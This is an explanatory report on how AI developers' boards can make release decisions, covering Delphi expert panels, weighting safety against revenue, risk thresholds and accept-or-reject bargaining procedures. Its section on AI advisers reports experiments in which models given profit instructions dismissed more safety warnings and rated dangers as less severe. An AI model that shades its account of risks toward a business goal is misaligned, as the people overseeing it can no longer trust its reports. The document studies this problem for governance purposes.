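A survey described in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) similarly separated questions of fact from questions of value. In mid-2024, 29 European experts judged separately how feasible and how desirable various developments in AI governance were. An expert could therefore call global cooperation desirable but unlikely, a distinction that a single question about support would have missed.

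### The Delphi method, round by round

A board can consult a panel of experts on disputes about facts. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons.

In the first round, each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names. In the second round, the experts can revise their answers or defend them. The organisers repeat this until the answers stop changing or the planned number of rounds is complete, and usually report the final mean or median. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, recommends 5 to 20 experts with different backgrounds.

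Anonymity protects panellists from social pressure and, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out, stops the most senior person from setting the answer in the first round. Without anonymity, a safety researcher at an AI developer would have to contradict the chief executive in front of colleagues. The protection is weaker on a panel of six people who work together, because they may recognise each other's arguments. A board could add outsiders to the panel or have the organiser rewrite the comments.

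### The MIT FutureTech panel on AI risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger panel. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The organisers invited 826 people, found through a database of authors and conference attendees or suggested by participants, and 163 of them took part. The organisers also advertised through professional networks and let experts nominate themselves. Among the experts who named their type of employer, more than two thirds worked for universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked for frontier AI companies.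 The panel therefore knew a lot about AI risk in general, but most members would not have seen a developer's unreleased models. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, including discrimination, cyberattacks and AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming no further AI-specific precautions and once assuming that companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective ones. They also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it.

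Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and the written comments, along with AI-generated summaries. To save time, the organisers filled in each person's earlier answers, which also made it easier to keep an answer than to change it. The paper reports the final ratings but not how far they moved between rounds, so it doesn't show how many experts changed their minds because of the exchange.

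| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

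These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The scale included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and harms such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. At the $10 million per life in Jones's model, a million deaths would equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. If two experts both answered 20%, one might have been thinking of an expensive wave of cybercrime and the other of a deadly pandemic. The organisers had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion, because some risks do more damage than that every year. Saeri and colleagues admit that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. A board that copied the scale would build a value judgment into its question about facts, so it would do better to ask about deaths and money separately.

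The experts still disagreed after three rounds, and Saeri and colleagues sort the disagreements by kind. They regard disputes about who is vulnerable as largely factual, because better evidence could settle them. Disputes about responsibility are largely about values. For example, the experts disagreed about whether suppliers of data and computing power should be responsible for harm that arises when many AI agents interact. More data would not settle how responsible these suppliers are for harm they contribute to only distantly. On severity, the experts differed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record.

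MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, adds that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The experts on the panel estimated the probabilities, but nobody asked them how much risk was acceptable, so the judgment that this risk is intolerable is not theirs. Two of the frameworks the paper cites are for American dams.

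The survey also had no questions about which precautions work, and its figures are for AI worldwide, not a single release. A developer's board would need its own panel to estimate, for example, how much three more months of testing would reduce the danger from one model.

An older survey has different limitations. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what developers of artificial general intelligence should do. Almost all agreed that developers should assess risks before release. But the experts answered only once, without seeing each other's reasons, and agreeing that developers "should" take a measure combines a belief that it works with a judgment that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

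### Whether Delphi panels are accurate or only agree

In experiments up to the late 1990s, Delphi panels were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary group discussions in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

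The improvement from Delphi can be small. *Improving deliberation* describes an experiment by the psychologist Janet Sniezek in which Delphi reduced forecasting error by 2.3% compared with simple averaging. Groups that handed the decision to one member reduced it by 7.5%, and the best individual members reduced it by 11.6%. A board would gain more from knowing which expert to trust than from another round of questions, but it usually learns who was right only after the outcome is known.

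Laboratory panels also differ from real ones in their members' expertise and the feedback they receive. Nobody can yet check most forecasts of AI catastrophe, so the experiments are only indirect evidence for using panels to make such forecasts. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* concludes that a Delphi study can support a claim about expert consensus and "nothing stronger", so agreement among experts that a safeguard works does not show that it does.

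Agreement can even make a panel less accurate. Suppose five experts put the chance of an incident at 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 20%, and the fifth has seen a worrying test result. If the organisers circulate only the average, 6.4%, the fifth expert may lose confidence and move toward the others. The panel would then be closer to agreement, but its estimate would reflect the test result less. If the organisers also circulate the experts' reasons, the other four may move up. The board should therefore see the answers from every round, the reasons for large changes and the number of people who dropped out.

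Choosing different experts may matter more than adding rounds. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. They describe their panel's estimates as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That margin is wide for a board, because a 20% risk and a 2% risk could lead to opposite decisions. As a precaution, a board could include questions that will be resolved soon, such as how often a model will break a restriction in next month's tests, and then give more weight to the panellists who predicted most accurately.

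A small panel can also use a modified Delphi process called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private estimate. The group then discusses the points on which its members differ most. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these. The experts don't have to agree or change their estimates, so the board can see how much real disagreement remains.

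### What a swing from worst to best is worth

When directors agree about the facts but not about the decision, the board needs to know how they weigh safety against revenue. Decision analysts find this out by asking how much it would be worth to move from the worst to the best outcome on each criterion. Asking "How important is safety, out of 100?" works poorly because it doesn't specify how much safety is at stake. Most people would call safety more important than money, but few would spend $1 billion to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a minor fault.

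Suppose a board scores its release plans from 0 to 100. On safety, 0 means a 10% chance of a serious incident in the first year, and 100 means no chance. On revenue, 0 means no income from the model that year, and 100 means $2 billion. The chair asks each director to imagine a plan that scores 0 on both and to choose one criterion to raise to 100. The director gives that increase 100 points and the other increase fewer. A director who gives revenue 100 points and safety 67 has a safety weight of 67/167, or about 0.4. A director who gives safety 100 points and revenue 25 has a safety weight of 0.8.

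Releasing the model now scores 40 on safety and 90 on revenue. Delaying it scores 80 and 70. In other words, the delay reduces the chance of an incident from 6% to 2% and costs $400 million. If w is the weight on safety, the totals are:

- release now: 40w + 90(1 − w)
- delay: 80w + 70(1 − w)

Delay gains 40w on safety and loses 20(1 − w) on revenue, so it wins when w is greater than one third.

| Weight on safety | Release now | Delay | Better plan |
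|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 72 | Release now |
| 0.4 | 70 | 74 | Delay |
| 0.8 | 50 | 78 | Delay |

The directors with weights of 0.4 and 0.8 have very different values. The first would give up about $133 million to reduce the chance of an incident by one percentage point, and the second would give up $800 million. But the delay costs only $100 million per point, so both support it. Their disagreement about the right weight doesn't affect the decision.

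Whether the two directors agree depends on the facts. The first wants the delay only if it raises the safety score above 70, which means an incident risk below 3%. The second wants it if the score rises above 45, which means a risk below 5.5%. They disagree if the risk after the delay would be between 3% and 5.5%. The board can therefore ask its expert panel whether three months of work would bring the risk below 3%. If the panel is confident that it would, both directors will want the delay.

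The swing question also keeps an arbitrary choice of scale from changing the board's decision. Suppose the board redefines a safety score of 0 as a 20% chance of an incident. Releasing now then scores 70 on safety, and delay scores 90. A director who kept a weight of 0.4 would now prefer release, by 82 to 78, although neither plan had changed. If the chair asks the swing question again, the same director should give safety more points, because removing a 20% risk is worth more than removing a 10% risk. The weight rises to about 0.57, and the director still prefers delay.

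Directors can exaggerate weights, just as they can exaggerate scores. The board can limit the effect by counting how many directors are above one third, because an extreme weight then counts no more than a moderate one on the same side of one third. At OpenAI, the mission-only rule also limits the choice of weights, because directors could give revenue weight only as a means to the mission.

### From weights to release thresholds

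A board cannot repeat this exercise for every model. It can instead adopt a risk appetite, a statement of how much of each kind of risk it will accept in pursuit of its aims. Weights alone are not enough, because they let enough revenue make up for any danger. For the director with a safety weight of 0.4, a plan with a 10% chance of an incident and $2 billion in revenue scores 60, higher than the 58 for a plan with no risk and $600 million in revenue.

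Other industries prevent such trades with fixed limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led review, gives two examples. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, safety engineers commonly require companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reductions would cost too much for what they achieve.

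The board in the example could write a similar statement. The figures are only illustrations, and a real board might want far lower ones.

| Chance of a serious incident in the first year | What the company does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Withholds the model, whatever the revenue | The board has already decided |
| 0.5% to 5% | Keeps reducing the risk while each percentage point costs less than $130 million | A board committee |
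| Below 0.5% | May release the model | Management |

The $130 million comes from the director with the lower weight, so both directors can accept it as a minimum. The 5% limit applies to the whole company, unlike an acceptability threshold, which is the minimum one stakeholder demands before approving a proposal. With a risk of 6%, the model in the example could not be sold now even if every director gave safety a weight of 0.2. Their weights would matter only after the risk fell below 5%.

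Engineers can measure how well an AI model performs on tests, but not directly whether it poses a 5% chance of an incident, so the board needs an estimate of the risk at each level of performance. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how a panel could supply one. Nine cybersecurity experts used the IDEA process to estimate the factors in a risk model of a cybercrime, such as a ransomware attack, at several levels of AI capability. For each factor and level, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. A single ransomware model alone required 50 such sets of answers from each expert.

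Suppose a board's expert panel estimates a 1% chance of a serious incident if a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, 3% if it solves 60% and 8% if it solves 80%. The board could then require stronger safeguards or a new estimate for any model that solves more than 60%. But if the experts' plausible range at 60% runs from 1% to 9%, the board must also decide whether the best guess or the highest plausible value has to stay below 5%. Experts can supply the range, but that choice belongs in the risk appetite because it depends on how cautious the board wants to be.

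AI developers mostly set capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels, without first stating an acceptable probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues object that a model's abilities are only a proxy for risk. The same hacking ability does more damage when more criminals have access to it or when hospitals run older software. A threshold that ignores these conditions also makes it hard to judge how strong safeguards should be. Capability tests are even less informative about harms to people's rights, which may not appear in a model's performance at all.

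The review found no settled way to define acceptable risk that connects it to actual harm, and no agreed baseline for comparison. Many developers assess how much risk a model adds to what already exists, but some compare it with their own previous model, others with a competitor's and others with human performance. If each new model is allowed to add one percentage point to the risk from the last, five releases can add five points without any of them breaking the rule. OpenAI's option to relax its requirements after a rival's release raises a similar concern.

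The third question is which method should guide a choice between release and delay when so much is uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues list weighing several criteria among the candidates, but consider these techniques largely untested for frontier AI. They are more critical of cost-benefit analysis, which handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly. The worked example has the same weakness, because it assumes the board knows the chance of an incident with and without a delay. A board that doubts its estimates could test whether its decision stays the same across a wide range of them, as planners do for climate risks.

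### AI advisers and hidden values

Directors could ask an AI model to summarise the evidence, estimate risks or rank options. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a panel in which AI models play both the experts and the mediator who summarises each round. Such a panel could answer far more questions than nine busy specialists. But if the experts are all versions of one model, they probably miss the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with separate experience.

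A model's advice also reflects values that its maker chose. Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tested this with two experiments in *Behavioural feasible set*. In the first, Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one dilemma, a food factory finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and can either keep producing or stop to find the source. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times without added pressure, and 50 times each under pressure from shareholders, from competitors and from a financial crisis.

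| Model | Cases in which pressure reversed the cautious or ethical majority answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

The totals differ because Park counted only dilemmas in which the model had favored that option without pressure. The two versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, had the same architecture, so the difference between them shows the effect of the later training. Neither commercial model reversed its answer in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty.

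Park treats this rigidity as a governance problem, because a company cannot easily obtain advice that conflicts with the vendor's values. A board worried about commercial pressure might see the rigidity as an advantage, since the financial crisis in the prompts gave the company a stronger reason to save money but did not make the contamination less dangerous. Still, a board should know that its adviser would probably recommend caution in almost any case, which makes the recommendation weak evidence about the particular one.

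In the second experiment, the two versions of Llama ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, 50 times each. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After training, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The training changed which group the model favored, but the rankings remained almost as unequal. Park ran this test only on a small model and gave it no instructions about the company's priorities. The test therefore shows the default weights a board might adopt by accident, but not whether the board could change them by stating its own priorities.

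Most companies get their AI models from an outside vendor. If the boards of OpenAI or Anthropic used their own company's models, they would be relying on a product supplied by the management they are supposed to supervise.

Users' instructions can distort advice too. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), by So, a professor at MIT's business school, tested eight models on three documents from a fictional manufacturer of cleaning products. Each document contained an ambiguous warning and a reassuring explanation from a company expert. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters, but a safety coordinator noted that they were still below the level that required a report to the board. Each model was given each document 50 times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 3,600 trials. The first set contained no business objective. The second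 told the model to maximise profitability, but also to avoid missing serious risks. The third had the same aim and listed the costs of both unnecessary warnings and missed ones.

The plain profit instruction increased the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%, compared with 66.0% when the instruction listed the costs on both sides. The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of their reasoning traces, but under the profit instruction they more often used financial arguments to dismiss it.

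The models also rated the same danger as less severe. This is the most troubling result for a board that wants to separate facts from values, because an instruction about the company's aims changed the models' account of the facts. A director who read only the summary would think the danger was smaller, and could not correct for the change by giving safety more weight.

In a further experiment with four models, instructions to maximise growth or efficiency had similar effects to the profit instruction. An instruction to pursue safety alone made almost no difference. The effect also varied widely between models, from about 21 points for OpenAI's o4-mini to close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. In a small follow-up, it almost disappeared when o4-mini reasoned for longer. These were not the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the effect may not carry over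 to current ones.

Because So deliberately chose ambiguous cases, the experiment cannot show that the models were wrong to dismiss a particular warning, only that the profit instruction made them dismiss more warnings. Every model reported obvious dangers, whatever its instructions. For a board, ambiguous cases are the ones that matter, because an obvious danger would probably reach it anyway.

Directors can run the same comparison on their own AI adviser by giving it a set of past safety reports with and without the company's usual instructions. Repeating So's main experiment would cost about $123. If the severity ratings change, directors should have the adviser assess the evidence without any business objective, and then apply their own weights.

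## Searching for a release plan that every stakeholder accepts

Majority and quadratic voting can both produce a plan that one stakeholder finds intolerable. Requiring unanimity prevents this by giving every stakeholder a veto, but the board then has to find a plan that meets everyone's minimum. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) describes a procedure in which stakeholders see proposed plans and answer only "accept" or "reject". It either finds a plan that all stakeholders accept or proves that none exists.

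The paper offers theorems and small worked examples but no trial with real stakeholders, and no AI developer's board is known to use the procedure. ARIA, the British research agency that supported the paper, used its call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2024) to ask for ways to bargain over irreconcilable differences in risk tolerance and for decision procedures that developers could adopt in their bylaws.

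### Mixtures, utilities and thresholds

A release plan can mix several options. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, give the example of a chatbot with two versions. The strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version's rates are 1% and 2%. A safety team will accept at most 0.5% harmful replies, so it rejects the lenient version. A hospital will accept at most 9% refusals, so it rejects the strict one. But if the developer randomly sends two thirds of conversations to the strict version and the rest to the lenient one, the average rates are about 0.47% and 8.7%, and both stakeholders accept. Any share between 62.5% and 70% for the strict version would work.

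Choo and colleagues describe each stakeholder by a set of numbers that the board never sees. A utility is the stakeholder's score for an option, from 0 to 1, and could measure safety, usefulness or anything else the stakeholder cares about. The acceptability threshold, written τ, is the lowest average score the stakeholder will approve. If a mixture gives the options shares x₁, x₂ and so on, and the stakeholder's utilities for them are u₁, u₂ and so on, the mixture's utility is

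U = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + xₘuₘ

and the stakeholder accepts it if U ≥ τ. The threshold often reflects what would happen otherwise. A customer might accept any plan that is at least as good, by the customer's own measure, as the system already in use.

Asking stakeholders for a yes or no requires less of them than asking for scores. A hospital may not want to share its private test data, and a safety team may be unable to state its standard as a number, but both can say whether they accept a concrete plan. The board also does not have to decide whether one stakeholder's 0.7 is worth as much as another's, as it would if it added up scores.

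### How the search works

The main example in the paper has three stakeholders, here called A, B and C, and three options.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

No option on its own is acceptable to all three stakeholders. B and C reject option 1, C rejects option 2, and A and B reject option 3. But all three accept a mixture of 25% option 1, 60% option 2 and 15% option 3. This mixture gives A, B and C utilities of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, above their respective thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3.

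The board can't see the table, so it has to find such a mixture by asking. It always proposes the plan with as much of option 1 as the answers so far allow, and uses option 2 to break ties, so it starts with option 1 alone. A accepts this and B rejects it. The board learns B's full constraint, the rule that separates the mixtures B accepts from those B rejects, only after this rejection.

The procedure first asks B about each pure option. B accepts option 2 and rejects the other two. As the share of an accepted option in a mixture with a rejected one grows, B's answer changes from "reject" to "accept" at exactly one turning point. The procedure finds this point by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. B rejects a mixture of half option 1 and half option 2, so the turning point is above 50% option 2. B then accepts 75% and 62.5% but rejects 56.25%. After eight answers about mixtures,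 the range has narrowed to between 62.1% and 62.5%.

Halving alone would never give the exact point, but the example assumes that utilities and thresholds come in steps of 0.1. The turning point must then be a fraction with a denominator of 10 or less, and the only one in that interval is 5/8, or 62.5%. The same method finds that B needs 40% of option 2 when the rest is option 3. These two points determine B's constraint:

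1.6x₂ + 0.6x₃ ≥ 1

The next proposal is 37.5% option 1 and 62.5% option 2, the most of option 1 that B will allow. A accepts, but C rejects, and the procedure learns that C needs at least 12.5% of option 3. It then proposes about 29.7% option 1, 57.8% option 2 and 12.5% option 3. A accepts this too, and the search ends without another question to B or C, because the proposal satisfies the constraints they already revealed. The procedure never learns A's constraint. The search takes 43 questions, compared with 57 for learning all three constraints.

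If the constraints learned so far contradict each other, no acceptable plan exists. In the paper's two-person example, one stakeholder gives option 1 a utility of 1 and option 2 a utility of 0, and the other does the reverse. Both have a threshold of 0.6, so each needs a mixture with at least 60% of their preferred option. Those shares add up to 120%, so no mixture can satisfy both.

If the search fails, the procedure can also identify a small group of stakeholders whose requirements cannot all be met together, without asking anyone further questions. The group never has more members than there are options. With three options and 50 stakeholders, it would have at most three members, and the board would know whom to invite to a negotiation.

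### How many questions it takes

Suppose there are n stakeholders and m options, and utilities and thresholds come in steps of ε. Learning one stakeholder's constraint takes O(m log(1/ε)) questions. In words, the number grows in proportion to the number of options and only slowly as the steps become finer. The whole search takes at most

O(n² + nm log(1/ε))

questions. The n² arises because, after each rejection, the procedure may have to put a new proposal to everyone whose constraint it has not learned.

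A randomised version suits cases with many stakeholders and few options. It learns the constraints of a random sample, proposes a plan, and makes the stakeholders who reject it more likely to be in the next sample. On average it takes O(nm log n + min{n, m³ log n} · m log(1/ε)) questions. When stakeholders greatly outnumber options, it learns the full constraints of only a small fraction of them. Choo and colleagues also prove that any procedure that is always right needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

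(n − min{n, m}) + (min{n, m} − 1) log(1/ε)

questions. The number must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders once they outnumber the options. There is no shortcut that guarantees everyone's consent without asking nearly everyone.

For a board with six stakeholders, three options and steps of 0.01, the basic procedure needs at most 219 questions, fewer than 40 for each stakeholder. That is easy if an automated test with a fixed pass mark supplies the answers, but impractical if each answer requires a week of human review. If the board's first plan happens to suit everyone, six questions are enough. The board may also need fewer questions if it first asks the stakeholders it expects to be strictest.

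Another reason to use small steps is that people's real standards may fall between them. A plan that passes in rounded numbers can then miss a real threshold by up to 2ε. With steps of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall could be 0.2, which is far too much for a safety requirement.

The guarantees also assume that everyone answers consistently. Teh and Goldberg show that a board can correct random mistakes by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. In the three-option example, a search takes at most 63 questions. If answers were wrong 10% of the time and the board wanted 95% confidence, their formula would require asking each question 23 times. This could work for a noisy automated test, but a person who hears the same question 23 times will probably just repeat their first answer, even if it was wrong.

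### Choosing among acceptable plans

The search stops at the first plan that everyone accepts, so the result depends on the order of the options. In the example, listing option 1 first leads to a plan with 57.8% of option 2, while listing option 2 first leads to one with 75% of option 2 and 12.5% of each of the others. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the result, much as a chair can by setting the order of votes.

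A board can avoid this by learning everyone's constraint and then applying a rule for choosing among the acceptable plans. The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it in 1950 for two people. Nash bargaining chooses the plan that maximises the product of the stakeholders' gains, where a gain is the amount by which a plan exceeds a stakeholder's threshold:

(U_A − τ_A) × (U_B − τ_B) × (U_C − τ_C)

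| Plan | Shares of options 1, 2 and 3 | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with option 1 listed first | 0.297, 0.578, 0.125 | 0.069 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search with option 2 listed first | 0.125, 0.750, 0.125 | 0 | 0.138 | 0 | 0 |
| The paper's illustration | 0.25, 0.60, 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.000020 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.218, 0.622, 0.160 | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.000030 |

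If any stakeholder gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule selects a plan that puts everyone above their threshold whenever one exists. It also reduces one stakeholder's gain only when the others' gains rise by more in proportion. Moving from the paper's illustrative plan to the Nash plan cuts A's gain by 43% but raises B's by 83% and C's by 41%.

Nash derived the rule from four conditions. No available plan should be better for everyone than the chosen one. The rule should treat people in identical positions identically. Its choice should not change when the board removes options it would not have chosen anyway, or when someone measures utility on a different scale. The last condition is especially useful here because the board can learn from accept-or-reject answers how one stakeholder's gains from different plans compare with each other, but not how they compare with anyone else's.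 Doubling all of A's gains doubles every product in the table and leaves the same plan on top. The board can therefore calculate the Nash plan from these answers alone, but it could not calculate the plan with the largest total gain.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of Nash's conditions to get a different rule for two people. Their rule gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain that person could have had. In the three-option example, extending their rule to three people leads to the same plan as Nash's rule, with each stakeholder getting a third of their largest possible gain. In other cases, the two rules can lead to different plans. Under Nash's rule, a new option that makes larger gains possible for one stakeholder can leave that stakeholder worse off. Kalai and Smorodinsky's condition rules this out, so a safety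 team that had to propose new safeguards might prefer their rule.

Either rule is more useful to a board for arbitrating disputes than for predicting what negotiators will do. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* assumes that both people are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill and fully know each other's preferences. Founders and safety researchers rarely meet those conditions.

### Risks that do not average out

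The chatbot example works because a rate of harmful replies is an average, and a mixture's average lies between those of its parts. Catastrophic risks may behave differently. Suppose a developer sends a random 10% of requests to a version that would explain how to make a weapon, and the rest to one that would refuse. The average rate of dangerous answers is 90% lower than if every request went to the first version. But someone who needs only one dangerous answer and asks 50 times has a 99.5% chance of getting one.

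To keep that person's chance of success below 1%, a careful stakeholder can reject every plan that gives the dangerous version a share above about 0.02%. The procedure would then work as intended. A stakeholder can also reject every plan that uses the dangerous version at all, for example because thieves could steal it however little traffic it received.

The method fails when a mixture is worse than its parts. An attacker might get half of a dangerous answer from one version and half from another, though neither would give the whole. A security team could reasonably accept each version alone but reject the two together. The method rules this out by assuming that anyone who accepts every pure option also accepts every mixture. Teh and Goldberg list other cases the model leaves out, such as stakeholders who care about how widely outcomes vary or who don't know the odds.

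Before the search begins, a board can protect itself by removing any option that exceeds a fixed limit on catastrophic risk, so that no mix of options can include it. The board can also ask every stakeholder, including those whose answers the procedure has inferred, to approve the final plan as a whole. This adds at most one question per stakeholder.

Mixtures also suit some decisions better than others. A company can divide traffic between two models, but to mix releasing now with waiting three months, it would have to choose between them at random. Few boards would want to explain to a regulator that they had released a dangerous model because of a lottery. For such decisions, the board can list intermediate plans, such as a release to a few selected customers, as separate options.

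### Overstated thresholds

Choo and colleagues set aside the possibility that stakeholders lie. Yet a stakeholder can easily overstate a threshold by rejecting plans that are good enough. If A pretends to need 0.62 instead of 0.6, the Nash plan shifts toward option 1. A's utility rises from 0.623 to 0.636, while B's falls from 0.746 to 0.733 and C's from 0.328 to 0.320. The incentive to overstate is even clearer under the basic search, which tends to leave people exactly at the thresholds they claim.

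Economists have long known of this weakness in bargaining rules. The collection *Bargaining and the Theory of Cooperative Games* includes a 1979 paper by Crawford and Varian and a 1981 paper by Sobel, both on distorted preferences.

Stakeholders who exaggerate their thresholds risk blocking a plan they would accept. If all three stakeholders in the example overstate their thresholds by just 0.03, no mixture passes, and the procedure gives the false result that they cannot agree. This risk might restrain stakeholders who want a deal, but not those who prefer the outcome of a failed search. If the company withholds the model when the search fails, a researcher who wants it withheld loses nothing by rejecting every plan.

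The board can make exaggeration harder by collecting thresholds before anyone sees the options, when people can't tell how much they could demand without ruling out every plan. It can also ask stakeholders to explain their thresholds. A hospital that has always tolerated a 9% refusal rate would struggle to justify a sudden limit of 5%. The best protection is an automated test with a published pass mark, though stakeholders may still argue about the mark when the board sets it.

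### Who should have a veto

Agreement becomes less likely as more stakeholders can veto a plan. If ten stakeholders each have a 90% chance of accepting a plan, and their answers are independent, all ten accept it only about 35% of the time. When they fail to agree, the existing system usually stays in place, so requiring unanimity favours whoever likes that system best.

This bias can be useful in a safety check. A new model has unknown faults, so it makes sense for a single serious failure to stop it. But the bias also protects a dangerous system that is already running. Suppose researchers discover that a deployed model helps people hack hospitals, and propose a safer but slower replacement. Under unanimity, one customer who dislikes the delay could keep the old model in use.

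To avoid favoring the existing system, the board can require everyone's approval for keeping it, as for any other option, and can set a date on which earlier approvals expire. If no option passes, the board would then fall back on whatever it considers safest, such as restricting access, rather than automatically keeping the existing system.

The board can also limit vetoes to stakeholders whose requirements are mandatory. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release on its own. Requiring unanimity would also give vetoes to investors and founders, who could then hold out for money. At OpenAI, directors could not lawfully treat an investor's minimum return as binding in a safety decision. A workable version might give vetoes only to the safety team, the security team and the lawyers. The board would then consult everyone else and choose among the plans those three groups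 accept.

A company with thousands of customers can't put every proposal to all of them, so it matters a great deal whom it asks. Teh and Goldberg prove that, with three or more options, a procedure that makes no random choices can't guarantee anything for the people it leaves out, however many questions it asks the others. A developer that always consults the same large customers may therefore miss a plan that everyone would have accepted. Random sampling works much better, though it still can't establish that everyone agrees. In simulations with 500 artificial stakeholders, plans based on a random sample of 120 had, on average, fewer than ten more rejections than the best possible plan.

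### When no plan passes

If a regulator limits the chatbot's harmful replies to 0.3%, at least 87.5% of conversations must go to the strict version. The hospital accepts at most 70%, so no mixture satisfies both the regulator and the hospital.

When no plan satisfies every stakeholder, Choo and colleagues recommend changing the options, for example by adding safeguards, instead of searching further. The failed search also gives engineers a target. If they could reduce the strict version's refusals from 12% to 10% without making it more harmful, sending exactly 87.5% of conversations to it would satisfy everyone. The board would then have to decide whether that improvement is worth the money and delay.

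Stakeholders can also trade concessions across issues. In the two-person example, each stakeholder needed 60% of a different option. Suppose the company must make the same choice for two products, and the first stakeholder gives one product 80% of the weight while the second gives 80% to the other. If each gets their preferred option for the product they care about most, both have an average utility of 0.8, well above 0.6. Deals like this distort the totals in quadratic voting, but they don't cause that problem here because the package only needs everyone's acceptance. However, two parties may trade away the safety of someone who isn't part of the negotiation, so the board should keep its fixed limits on risk out of such deals.

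If neither approach works, any plan will break someone's limit. Teh and Goldberg propose choosing the plan with the fewest rejections, but that does not settle whose limit to break. Sending 70% of conversations to the strict version breaks only the regulator's limit, and sending 87.5% breaks only the hospital's, so both plans have one rejection. Counting rejections also ignores how far a plan exceeds a limit. Using the strict version for every conversation would exceed the hospital's limit by 3 percentage points, compared with 1.75 points at 87.5%, but each plan counts as one rejection.

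Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, measure the size of shortfalls instead. For each stakeholder, they measure how far the plan's shares of the options are from those of the nearest plan the stakeholder would accept. They don't add up percentage points, because a tenth of a point of harmful replies may be far more serious than a tenth of a point of refusals. Their formula can give extra weight to the largest shortfalls. In the chatbot example, any such extra weight leads to a compromise halfway between the two limits, with 78.75% of conversations going to the strict version. Harmful replies would be 0.37% and refusals about 9.9%, so the plan would break both limits, including a legal one. A board that uses the formula should first treat as fixed any requirements it has no right to relax. Here that leaves only the hospital's limit open to negotiation, and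 the board can ask the hospital what it would need in return for accepting 10.75% refusals.

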